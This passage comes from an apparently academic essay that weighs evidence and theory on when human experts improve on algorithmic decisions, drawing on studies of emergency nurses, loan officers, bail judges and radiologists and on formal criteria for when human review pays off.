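If the argument is right, experts should have less to add once a model can use what they write. The closest test comes from six emergency departments in New York. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 1.8 million past visits to predict whether a patient would be admitted. Its inputs included the nurses' triage notes and the severity rating given at triage. Nurses made the same prediction for 46,912 new visits and were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the model. When the researchers combined the two by a simple vote, accuracy was 86.2%, slightly worse than the model alone.

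Nover and colleagues conclude that the nurses' predictions added no value. This fits the argument, because the model already had the nurses' notes, which contained much of what they had noticed. But a vote can discard information that a fitted rule would use, so the predictions may still have had value. The study also didn't measure how much the nurses would have added to a model without their notes, so it cannot show that their advantage shrank. A hospital could test this by running ExpertTest twice, first without the notes in X and then with them.

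Other studies show that what experts write contains useful information, but do not test what the experts could still add. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used loan officers' written assessments of 2,460 small-business loans from a Chinese bank. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, a model without the text assigned the higher risk to the defaulter 62% of the time. Adding the text raised this to 66–69%, depending on the method. Only 60 borrowers defaulted, so these figures are uncertain.

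Some useful information in notes is hard to find elsewhere in the record. In *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025), researchers had a GPT model rate patients' health and risks from their clinical notes. A simple model based only on these ratings outperformed one based on 70 features from the electronic record. Among the patients whose predicted risk rose most once the ratings were added, the researchers found notes about palliative care, halting treatment or refusing invasive procedures.

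The size of the gain depends on how a model uses the text. *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025) reports that adding physicians' notes improved a standard measure of accuracy by about 2.3% for predicting death and 3.0% for predicting readmission. *From Sentiment to Signal* reports that reducing notes to a single score for positive or negative tone adds almost nothing to predictions of death. It contrasts this with a model that detected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which 73% of the selected predictors came from the content of notes.

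Extra information may also help a better model less, even if nobody records anything new. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) gave the same additional market data to two statistical models that forecast company results. The data reduced the simpler model's error by 0.60% and the richer model's by only 0.14%, which suggests that the richer model had already inferred some of the same information from public records. An expert's private information could likewise add less to a better model.

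### Reasons to leave the decision with the expert

Much expertise is tacit, as defenders of expert authority can point out. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is very ill without being able to explain why. This is a problem for a method that relies on notes, but the fitted rule requires only a verdict, which the nurse can still give. The nurse could also give a probability, to distinguish a strong suspicion from a slight one.

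The reply is more convincing for rare facts. Glotz's friend was usually wrong to overrule the table, so a rule fitted to the friend's verdicts would keep predicting that Glotz will go, even on the Fridays when he has a broken leg. The friend could solve this by reporting the reason. But if the reason has never come up before, there are no past cases to show how much weight it deserves, so someone or something has to judge it from general knowledge. A score with nine inputs cannot do this, though a capable language model might do it well.

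Tacit knowledge may also justify giving an expert authority over only some cases. In the follow-up on bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues considered policies that, for each of the seven subsets, either admit everyone, send everyone home or follow the doctor. One policy followed the doctor only in the subset where the doctor's judgment added most, and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 54% of the patients who did not need care, compared with 77% for the doctors. But it identified only 97.4% of the patients who did need care, below the 99% expected under guidelines.

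Another reply is that recording takes time and loses information. Free text can hold a clinician's reasoning and facts that fit no box on a form. But *Multimodal data for predictive medicine* lists many obstacles to using free text, including jargon, typos, local customs and privacy law. Asking experts to explain themselves may not be worth the effort either. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) found that adding experts' reasons to the training data of a model that classified cancer reports helped only modestly, and less than adding more labelled reports.

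AI has made recording easier. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million clinical encounters a week. But AI-written text may leave out what made the expert's account useful. When Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the loan officers' assessments, the prediction model became better at ranking borrowers overall but worse on a measure that focuses on the rare defaulters. They suggest that the rewriting softened the language and made risky borrowers sound more like safe ones. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that loan applications also conveyed less information about the borrowers when ChatGPT helped write them.

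The most serious reply is that people discover some facts only because they are responsible for looking. The emergency doctor learned about the blood thinner by asking. If the algorithm made the decision, the doctor might stop asking, and the notes would contain less for the algorithm to use.

Models that use clinical records may depend on clinicians' judgment more than their accuracy suggests. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early sepsis model from Epic, a health-record software company. Given a patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the right patient 62% of the time. This fell to 47%, no better than a coin toss, when researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. The model seems to have relied on clinicians' suspicions,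 but Yang and colleagues warn that the exclusion also changes the set of patients being compared, so the drop does not measure this reliance exactly. A newer version lost only about two percentage points in a similar check.

Whether people need authority to keep looking is a separate question. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this as a choice between several options. The AI finds the employer's best option with probability E. The worker dislikes effort, but by making effort e learns about the options with probability e. The worker's favorite option gives the employer a share α of the employer's best possible value, and the employer's favorite gives the worker a share β of the worker's best possible value. In a simple version, the worker makes effort 1 − Eβ with the final say and 1 − E without it.

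Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.5. If E is 0.6, the worker's effort is 0.7 with authority and 0.4 without it. The employer then gets 74% of the best possible value if the worker decides and 73% if the AI decides. If E rises to 0.75, the employer gets 78% if the worker decides and 80% if the AI does, so the employer should let the AI decide. If the worker and employer have the same goals, β is 1 and effort is the same either way. In this model, therefore, authority motivates only workers whose goals differ from their employer's, but the model leaves out professional pride and the fear of blame. A hospital could also assign the questions about medication to a nurse and check that the nurse asks them.

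Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loans that a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI model used more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then questioned the applicant in an online meeting of about 30 minutes and made the final decision. On average, the officers' decisions earned less than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. Officers did better when their comments mentioned facts such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit, and worse when they had personal connections to the borrower. The lender did not test having officers hold the meetings and write comments while the AI made the decisions, so the study cannot show whether letting officers decide added anything beyond their questions.

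## When extra information improves the decision

The Chinese loan officers had useful facts but still did worse on average than the AI. Extra information improves decisions only if it changes some of them and the benefit of the good changes outweighs the harm of the bad ones plus the effort of review. That depends on how often the human is right when the AI is wrong, and on how well the human can recognise those cases.

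### What a second verdict is worth

ExpertTest can detect private information, but it does not put a value on it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, do so by imagining an ideal decision-maker. This person knows how often each combination of verdicts and outcomes occurs, and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. Let R(V) be the average payoff that the ideal decision-maker earns when given only the information V. If A is the AI's decision and Ŷ is the human's verdict, then the human's verdict adds

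ACIV(Ŷ; A) = R(A and Ŷ) − R(A).

Agent-complementary information value (ACIV) is zero if Ŷ reveals nothing about the outcome beyond what A reveals, or if what it adds is never enough to change the best action. Swapping A and Ŷ gives the value that the AI adds to the human's decisions.

To estimate ACIV, a hospital could fit one model that predicts the outcome from A alone and another that predicts it from both A and Ŷ. It would then choose the best action according to each model and compare the average payoffs on patients not used to fit the models. The difference estimates how much the verdict would raise the average payoff if someone used it perfectly. A doctor with the final say may achieve a much smaller gain or make the decisions worse.

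Information that is useless alone can improve a decision when combined with other information. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an abstract example with two random bits, which we can adapt to blood transfusions. Suppose there are only two blood groups, equally common, and a transfusion is safe if and only if the patient's group matches the bag's. A nurse who knows only the patient's group cannot predict safety better than chance, and neither can a computer that has only the bag's group. Together they can predict it perfectly. ACIV captures this because it measures how much the nurse's information adds to the computer's.

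### A thousand cases

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A human answers the same questions without seeing the AI's answers and gets 750 right, including 40 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong.

| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 710 | 190 | 900 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Human review could correct the AI in the 4% of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong (the opportunity), but it could also introduce errors in the 19% where the AI is right and the human is wrong (the risk). The result depends on how the 230 disagreements are resolved.

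| Rule | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Follow the human at every disagreement | 40 | 190 | 750 |
| Follow the human only when the human feels certain | 25 | 5 | 920 |
| Choose perfectly at every disagreement | 40 | 0 | 940 |

An opportunity of 4% does not by itself show that the human knows anything, since a coin toss would be right in about 50 of the AI's 100 errors, an opportunity of 5%. The human's verdicts are informative because the human agrees with the AI in 79% of the cases the AI gets right but in only 60% of those it gets wrong, whereas a coin would agree half the time in both. When the human agrees, the chance that the AI is right rises from 90% to 92%, and when the human disagrees, it falls to 83%.

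But 83% is still well above half. If these rates are the same for "yes" and "no" answers, an ideal decision-maker who saw only the two verdicts would follow the AI every time. The ACIV of the human's verdicts is therefore zero when the payoff is the number of correct answers, even though the verdicts carry information. If the human also marks the 30 disagreements where they feel certain, the ACIV rises to 0.02 per case, or 20 more correct answers in total.

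The value also depends on the payoff. If the task is to state the probability that the AI is right, even the plain verdicts lower the mean squared error slightly, from 0.0900 to 0.0884. They could help a lot if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, a 17% chance that the AI has wrongly sent a patient home may be reason enough to admit the patient.

### How much of the value people use

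Guo and colleagues tested whether an AI with a higher ACIV helps people more. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Two of the features, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, were labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on altered scales, so people could make little sense of them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to reduce its accuracy, and the other used only the four understandable features. Both AIs missed the true price by about 14% on average, but the six-feature AI had about 1.8 times the ACIV.

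On average, the six-feature AI reduced people's percentage errors by 6.24 points and the four-feature AI by 5.96. The gap was larger among participants who saw a new kind of explanation that highlighted the features behind the AI's complementary information. For them, the six-feature AI reduced errors by 6.94 points and the four-feature AI by 5.31. The six-feature AI reduced errors by only 5.88 points with a standard explanation and 5.96 with none. If the groups were of similar size, the four-feature AI must have averaged about 6.3 points in those two conditions. So the six-feature AI, which had more to add, seems to have helped slightly less than the four-feature AI unless the explanation highlighted what it added.

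Other data also suggest that people leave much of the value unused. Guo and colleagues reanalysed 34,783 predictions that 1,088 people made on four tasks, before and after AI advice. People's mean squared error fell by between 12% and 37% of the ACIV, depending on the task. Guo and colleagues conclude that ACIV predicts how much people improve, but the fit is loose. The advice had a higher ACIV for a task based on census data than for one about cities, yet it reduced errors less than half as much on the census task.

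In a study of deepfakes, which are videos manipulated by AI, the gap was larger. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, while people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so they would have preserved more than twice as much by copying the AI.

These studies mostly measure what an AI adds to human decisions, but what people add to an AI's decisions is more relevant to human review. Guo and colleagues' best evidence on this comes from chest X-rays. They compared five image models with radiologists' written reports, using blood tests for signs of heart trouble as the outcome. The reports and each model contained information that the other lacked. Unlike the labels in the study of collapsed lungs, the blood test results did not depend on other radiologists' judgment.

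### The break-even point

Suppose a hospital reviews n cases at a cost of c each. The reviewers make g good overrides, each worth v, and b bad ones, each doing harm h. The review step pays off if

g × v > b × h + n × c.

In the 1,000-case example, let v and h both be 1. A human who overrides only when certain gains 25 − 5 = 20, so reviewing every case is worthwhile only if each review costs less than 0.02, a fiftieth of the value of one correction. If the hospital could identify 200 cases that contain all 30 overrides and review only those, the limit would rise to 0.10 per review. If a bad override does five times as much harm as a good one provides benefit, the net gain is zero even when review is free.

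A reviewer who has already looked at a case can ignore the effort of looking when deciding whether to override the AI. Overriding is then worthwhile if the probability that the AI is wrong exceeds h/(v + h), where v is the benefit of a good override and h is the harm of a bad one. This threshold is one half when the two are equal. The human in the example was right in 25 of 30 overrides, or 83%, but with so few overrides the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%. If the harm of a bad override were three times the benefit of a good one, the threshold would be 75%, which falls within that range, and the hospital would need more data.

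*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for checking what software has read from financial documents. If p is the probability that an entry is correct, r is the probability that it is wrong after review, and L is the loss from an error, then review pays off when

p < 1 − r − c/L.

In the example, p is 0.9. If the human overrides the AI only when certain, 80 errors remain, so r is 0.08 and c/L must be below 0.02 for review to be worthwhile, as before. If the human overrides the AI at every disagreement, 250 errors remain, so r is 0.25 and review is worse than using the AI alone, even if it costs nothing.

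One of the AI's two possible answers may also be worse to get wrong than the other. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that predicts whether water in the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They weighted a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily as a review. With these weights and a perfect reviewer, a day that the model calls safe is worth reviewing if the chance of error exceeds 1%, while a day that it calls warm is worth reviewing only if that chance exceeds 33%.

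Yu and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which days to review. A second model, trained to predict the first model's errors, ranked the risky days slightly better than the first model's own confidence did. But it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%, and the total cost per day was higher, at 0.567 against 0.416, where a review costs 1. Even with a good ranking, a hospital or river authority can end up with higher costs if it sets the threshold for review in the wrong place.

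Handing a reviewer all the decisions in a fixed set of cases raises accuracy exactly when the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that set. The reviewer's accuracy on the set can differ from their overall accuracy. The human in the 1,000-case example is right 75% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when the AI is wrong. A hospital that sends this reviewer the cases in which the AI is most likely to be wrong cannot assume that the reviewer will be right 75% of the time.

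Time spent reviewing an AI draft also delays the reviewer's other work, which *Queue & AI* (2026) models as a queue of tasks. Below some level of risk, checking the draft is not worth the delay. A draft worth checking on a quiet morning might therefore not be worth checking on a busy night.

### How selective a reviewer must be

If the stakes are equal and review is free, the break-even condition reduces to g > b. Campagner and colleagues call this condition Human Correction. It means that when the final decision follows the human against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. They prove that if the AI is more accurate than the human, and the team keeps every answer on which the two agree, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for synergy, their term for the complementarity defined earlier. The team's answers differ from the AI's only where someone overrides it, so the team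 gets g − b more answers right than the AI does. Because the AI is more accurate than the human, a team that beats the AI also beats the human.

If the human is more accurate than the AI, the team must meet the corresponding condition, called Algorithmic Correction. In the cases where the human defers to the AI, the human's own judgment must have been wrong more often than right.

These conditions are close to bookkeeping, but they become more useful when we combine them with opportunity and risk. Let s be the share of opportunities that a reviewer takes, and t the share of risks that turn into bad overrides. With free review, overriding pays off if

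s/t > (risk/opportunity) × (h/v).

The ratio s/t measures how selective the reviewer is. It equals 1 for a reviewer who picks disagreements at random. The 1,000-case example has 4.75 times as many risks as opportunities, so with equal stakes the reviewer needs a ratio above 4.75 to improve on the AI's decisions. A reviewer who overrides the AI in 25 of the 40 opportunities and only 5 of the 190 risks has a ratio of about 24.

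That is far better than the clinicians did in Campagner and colleagues' data sets. The following figures come from the published counts for the four data sets in which the AI was more accurate. The clinicians answered first and then saw the AI's answer, so an override here means that they kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

| Data set | Opportunity | Risk | Ratio needed | Ratio achieved |
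|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 14.4% | 18.3% | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 9.9% | 20.6% | 2.08 | 1.45 |
| Bleeding potential in endoscopy videos | 9.4% | 19.9% | 2.11 | 1.34 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 8.9% | 11.9% | 1.35 | 1.29 |

In all four studies, the clinicians did better than chance at choosing when to override the AI, but their bad overrides still outnumbered their good ones. The difference was small in the bowel study, with 336 good overrides and 350 bad ones. All four studies used a simulated AI, so the results may not apply to doctors who have had years to learn a real tool's weaknesses.

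In the three data sets where the team beat both the clinicians and the AI, the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. So none of the seven data sets has an example of people improving on a more accurate AI, which is the case that matters most for the argument about private information.

In one of the three successes, a study of spinal X-rays, the orthopaedists sometimes abandoned answers they shared with the AI. This corrected 10 shared errors but spoiled 16 shared correct answers, a net loss of 6. Campagner and colleagues show that a team can still succeed despite such losses if its overrides gain more. The orthopaedists made 45 good overrides and 9 bad ones, a net gain of 36. Giving way to the AI also fixed 38 of their errors and introduced 5, a net gain of 33.

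### Why confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that when a reviewer doesn't know which of two judges is right, following the more confident one can backfire, even if both are perfectly calibrated. If a doctor is perfectly calibrated, then, for example, exactly 90% of the patients given a 90% chance of needing care do need it.

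Here are 82 made-up patients, constructed by the method that the proof uses.

| Patients | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Need care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 20% | No |
| 36 | 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | Yes |
| 4 | 20% | 90% | No |
| 36 | 100% | 90% | Yes |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | Yes |

The doctor gives 40 patients a 90% chance of needing care, and 36 of them need it. One of the five patients given a 20% chance needs care, as do all 37 given a 100% chance. The doctor is therefore calibrated, and so is the AI. If the doctor and the AI each admit the patients they rate above 50%, each makes the right decision for 77 of the 82.

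Suppose the hospital follows whichever judge's probability is further from 50%. It admits all eight patients who get 90% from one judge and 20% from the other, though none of them needs care. The hospital is right about 74 patients, fewer than either judge gets right alone. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55% for the same eight patients and leads to the same mistakes.

Yet a hospital with these records could get all 82 patients right just by noticing that patients never need care when one judge gives 90% and the other gives 20%. The doctor's 90% is correct on average over 40 patients, but badly wrong for the four to whom the AI gives 20%. Neither judge's record alone shows this, however well calibrated the judge is.

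The theorem generalises the example. Call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate judge, whatever the population. Peng and colleagues consider every fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same judge, apart from ties at exactly 50% and cases in which another judge is certain. The proof works by building a population that defeats any other rule:

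1. If a rule does not always follow one judge, then for each judge there is some set of probabilities, none of them 0% or 100%, at which the rule contradicts that judge.
2. Take one such set, and create a type of patient, type 0, for whom the rule's answer is wrong. Add a type 1 that the first judge cannot tell apart from type 0, a type 2 that the second judge cannot tell apart from type 0, and so on. All the added types have the opposite outcome to type 0. Each judge recognises every other type perfectly.
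3. Choose how common each type is so that every judge is calibrated at the chosen probabilities.
4. Each judge now errs only on the rarer of the two types that they confuse, while the rule errs on all of type 0. The rule therefore cannot beat any judge, and it does strictly worse than the judge it contradicted.
5. Do the same for every judge and merge the populations in equal parts. The rule is now less accurate than all of them.

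The top three rows of the table are one such population and the bottom three are another. Ties at 50% need a separate argument.

Certainty is an exception because a calibrated judge who says 100% is always right, so nothing the other judge knows could change the answer. At 95%, the judge is wrong 5% of the time, and those errors may all fall in the cases where the judges disagree. Peng and colleagues suggest one arrangement that the theorem allows, in which one judge makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

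The human in the 1,000-case example does not quite qualify for the theorem's guarantee, because they felt certain 30 times and were wrong 5 of those times. Their overrides are justified instead by the record of 25 good ones and 5 bad ones, which is evidence about how the human and the AI perform together.

The theorem concerns guarantees, not how often such populations occur in real hospitals. Campagner and colleagues summarise it as showing that synergy is generally impossible for rules based only on each agent's accuracy. This understates the theorem's scope, since it also covers rules that use each judge's probability in each case. It also overstates the conclusion, since the theorem leaves open that such a rule may work well in a particular population. The theorem applies only when judgments are scored by counting correct answers to yes-or-no questions. If they are scored by squared error,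 averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worse judge.

Peng and colleagues identify two ways to do better. The first is to combine judgments whose errors are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, where a majority of jurors beats a single juror because each is right more often than not and their errors are unrelated. Nobody can guarantee that a doctor and an AI looking at the same patient will make unrelated errors. The second is to learn from past cases that record the expert's answer, the AI's answer and the outcome, as the method based on indistinguishable subsets does.

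### When nobody has measured one of the judges

Outcomes can be slow or expensive to collect. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines what can be done without them. In its model, a scientist forecasts the result of an experiment and can cheaply ask an AI for its forecast too. The scientist knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how the two sets of forecasts vary together, but not how closely the AI's forecasts match the actual results. They want a rule for using the AI's forecasts that improves on their own in every case they consider plausible.

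If the scientist knew how accurate the AI was, almost any new information in its forecasts would help, because the scientist could work out how much weight to give it. Without knowing this, the scientist can't be sure even whether to adjust up or down. When the AI's forecast is surprisingly high, raising one's own makes sense if the AI's forecast reflects something true. But if the two tend to make the same errors, the AI may be repeating the mistake that already made the scientist's forecast too high, and raising it further would make it less accurate. A person who ignores this overlap counts the same evidence twice, a problem that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses as correlation neglect.

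Byun and Wilder give an exact condition for rules that add a positive multiple of the AI's forecast to the scientist's. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that the scientist considers possible, and γ the largest possible covariance between the two forecasters' errors. Let ν be the share of the variation in the scientist's forecasts that is error. Some such rule is guaranteed to help if and only if

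γ < δ × ν.

If the errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, γ is zero or less, and any positive δ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the condition limits how large the shared error can be. For example, if δ is 0.4, the limit is 0.2 when half of the variation in the scientist's forecasts is error, and 0.04 when only a tenth is. Byun and Wilder describe relying on the AI under positive correlation as a step towards automation, because the weakness of the human's forecasts justifies that reliance. They reach similar conclusions for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment.

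The mathematics does not depend on which forecaster is human. In most review steps the roles are reversed, because the institution has tested the AI but has never measured the reviewer. Then ν is the share of error in the AI's forecasts. As the AI improves, ν shrinks, and the AI and the reviewer can have less error in common before the guarantee fails. An institution with a very accurate AI therefore has more reason to measure its reviewers before letting them change the AI's answers.

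Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between errors in human forecasts and errors in forecasts by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. The correlation was 0.216 on 43 social science survey experiments and 0.963 on 181 questions from ForecastBench, which covers markets, data series and world events.

The second figure should be treated with caution. The mean squared error on ForecastBench was 0.514 for the humans and 0.451 for GPT-5, but answering 50% to every question would give an error of 0.25 or less. Telling the model to predict the opposite of typical forecasters cut its error to 0.216. These results suggest a problem with the data or the scoring. Two forecasters' errors can also be correlated when neither has made a mistake. If both give a 50% chance of rain, they have the same error whether or not it rains.

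The survey experiments are easier to interpret. Byun and Wilder tried several prompts meant to make the AI's errors differ from the humans', but only the instruction to be contrarian made the correlation between their errors negative, moving it from 0.216 to −0.338. The AI's own mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell slightly, from 0.00510 to 0.00490. The best forecast based on the humans alone had an error of 0.00524.

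Collecting joint records solves the problem only if the pattern in them holds in new cases. Byun and Wilder fitted a combination of human and AI forecasts on all topics except one, then tested it on the remaining one. On some topics it did as well as a combination fitted to the topic itself, or better. On experiments about attitudes to immigration, its error was about six times as large. A hospital that has learned when to trust its doctors over an AI for bleeding patients would have to check that rule again before applying it to patients with chest pain.

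## What experts do when they may overrule an algorithm

Few institutions keep the joint records that would show when to trust an expert over an algorithm. Most let the expert decide when to overrule the algorithm. Studies of bail judges and doctors show how well this works.

### Bail judges in one city

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age, prior arrests and pending charges, and recommended release in about 84% of cases. The judges could overrule it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those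 it recommended detaining.

Unlike the sentencing judges described earlier, these judges had a single legal goal, which was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again. The judges also had information that the algorithm ignored. A report on each case gave details of the charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer, for example about mental illness or a threat to a witness. The judges generally used this report to decide before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

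It is hard to tell whether an override was right, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge who jails someone against the algorithm's advice may have prevented a crime or locked up a harmless person. Angelova and colleagues get around this by using the court's rota, which gave judges on comparable shifts similar defendants:

1. Choose a cutoff on the risk score, and keep only the defendants at or below it.
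2. For each judge, work out what share of these defendants the judge released, and what share of those released went on to commit misconduct.
3. Fit a line through the 62 judges and extend it to the point where a judge releases 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone below the cutoff went free, which is what the algorithm would do at that cutoff.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70% to 100%.
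5. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step separates skill from leniency. If a judge releases more defendants than the algorithm recommends but ranks them by risk exactly as it does, those released will have the same misconduct rate as if the algorithm had chosen that many. A judge can do better or worse than the algorithm at the same release rate only by ranking defendants differently.

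On average, the defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The other 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

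Based on the standard errors, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 78% to nearly all of them, and the share who did worse than chance could be from 42% to 97%. The comparison with chance also depends heavily on the line in step 3, which implies that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if everyone had been released. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. For both rates to be right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges would have been jailing the safer people. But if the 14.7% is too low by one point, which is its standard error, the 9% rises to about 15%, and the judges' choices look close to random.

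The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. It holds when the researchers count only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges were therefore probably not just worried about a different kind of misconduct. When the researchers replaced the city's simple scoring system with a machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

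### What the better judges did differently

The judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. This shows that some judges were more skilled than others, but it does not show that the best judges were better than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues label a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability that the judge does worse than the algorithm is below 90%, so a judge who is probably worse than the algorithm can still qualify. Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher. Some of this gap may be luck, because the researchers used the same outcomes to sort the judges and to compare the groups.

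The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded features. They also had similar experience, demographics and political affiliations. The only background that mattered was police work. Former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, so something beyond the recorded features was helping them. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, which means they would have made better decisions by responding to those inputs as they usually did and ignoring everything else they knew about the case.

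The two groups used the reports differently. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither is a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant cases. After a hearing about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, and less to demographic facts such as race.

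Since many of these facts were already written down, the court could add them to the algorithm, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. But this might not capture what the best judges knew. When the researchers added the facts they had coded from the reports to the imitation of the high-skill judges, the imitation still accounted for almost none of the 1.5-point advantage, although the estimate is imprecise. The judges may have noticed details that the researchers didn't code.

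Another possibility is that the better judges changed defendants' behaviour as well as predicting it. They were 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will look like a good forecaster. Hospital admission posed the same problem for ExpertTest. We cannot tell from the bail data how much of the better judges' advantage comes from this effect.

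Overrides also don't always reflect what a judge believes about risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change what judges risk by making certain decisions. For example, a judge may find it easier to release someone when some of the blame for a bad outcome would fall on the algorithm. A judge with useful private information might then withhold it because acting on it without the algorithm's support is risky.

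Studies of other professions have mostly had similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite one in which hiring managers who often overrode a job test made worse hires, and another in which most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't apply.

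### Radiologists with an AI and a patient history

The bail study cannot show what the judges would have decided without the report or the algorithm, but an experiment can test such questions by giving experts each kind of information separately. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this with 227 professional radiologists, who examined chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history, which included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, was private information because the AI had only the X-ray.

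The study first appeared in 2023 and tested an AI from 2019, so it does not show what current systems can do. It is useful because it closely tracks what experts do with a prediction. Given one patient with a condition and one without, the AI assigned the higher probability to the right patient 85% of the time, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own judgment would have been right 88% of the time, so the radiologists did have something to add.

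Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. This figure may slightly overstate the history's value, because the correct answers came from five specialists who had also seen it. Seeing the AI's predictions did not reduce the average error, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's and the AI was usually more accurate. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a patient did not have the condition, and did harm when the AI was unsure.

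Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The fitted model can be written in terms of odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p):

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI evidence)^0.26.

The AI evidence is the AI's odds divided by the odds for a typical patient. Someone who correctly combined two independent pieces of evidence would set both exponents to 1.

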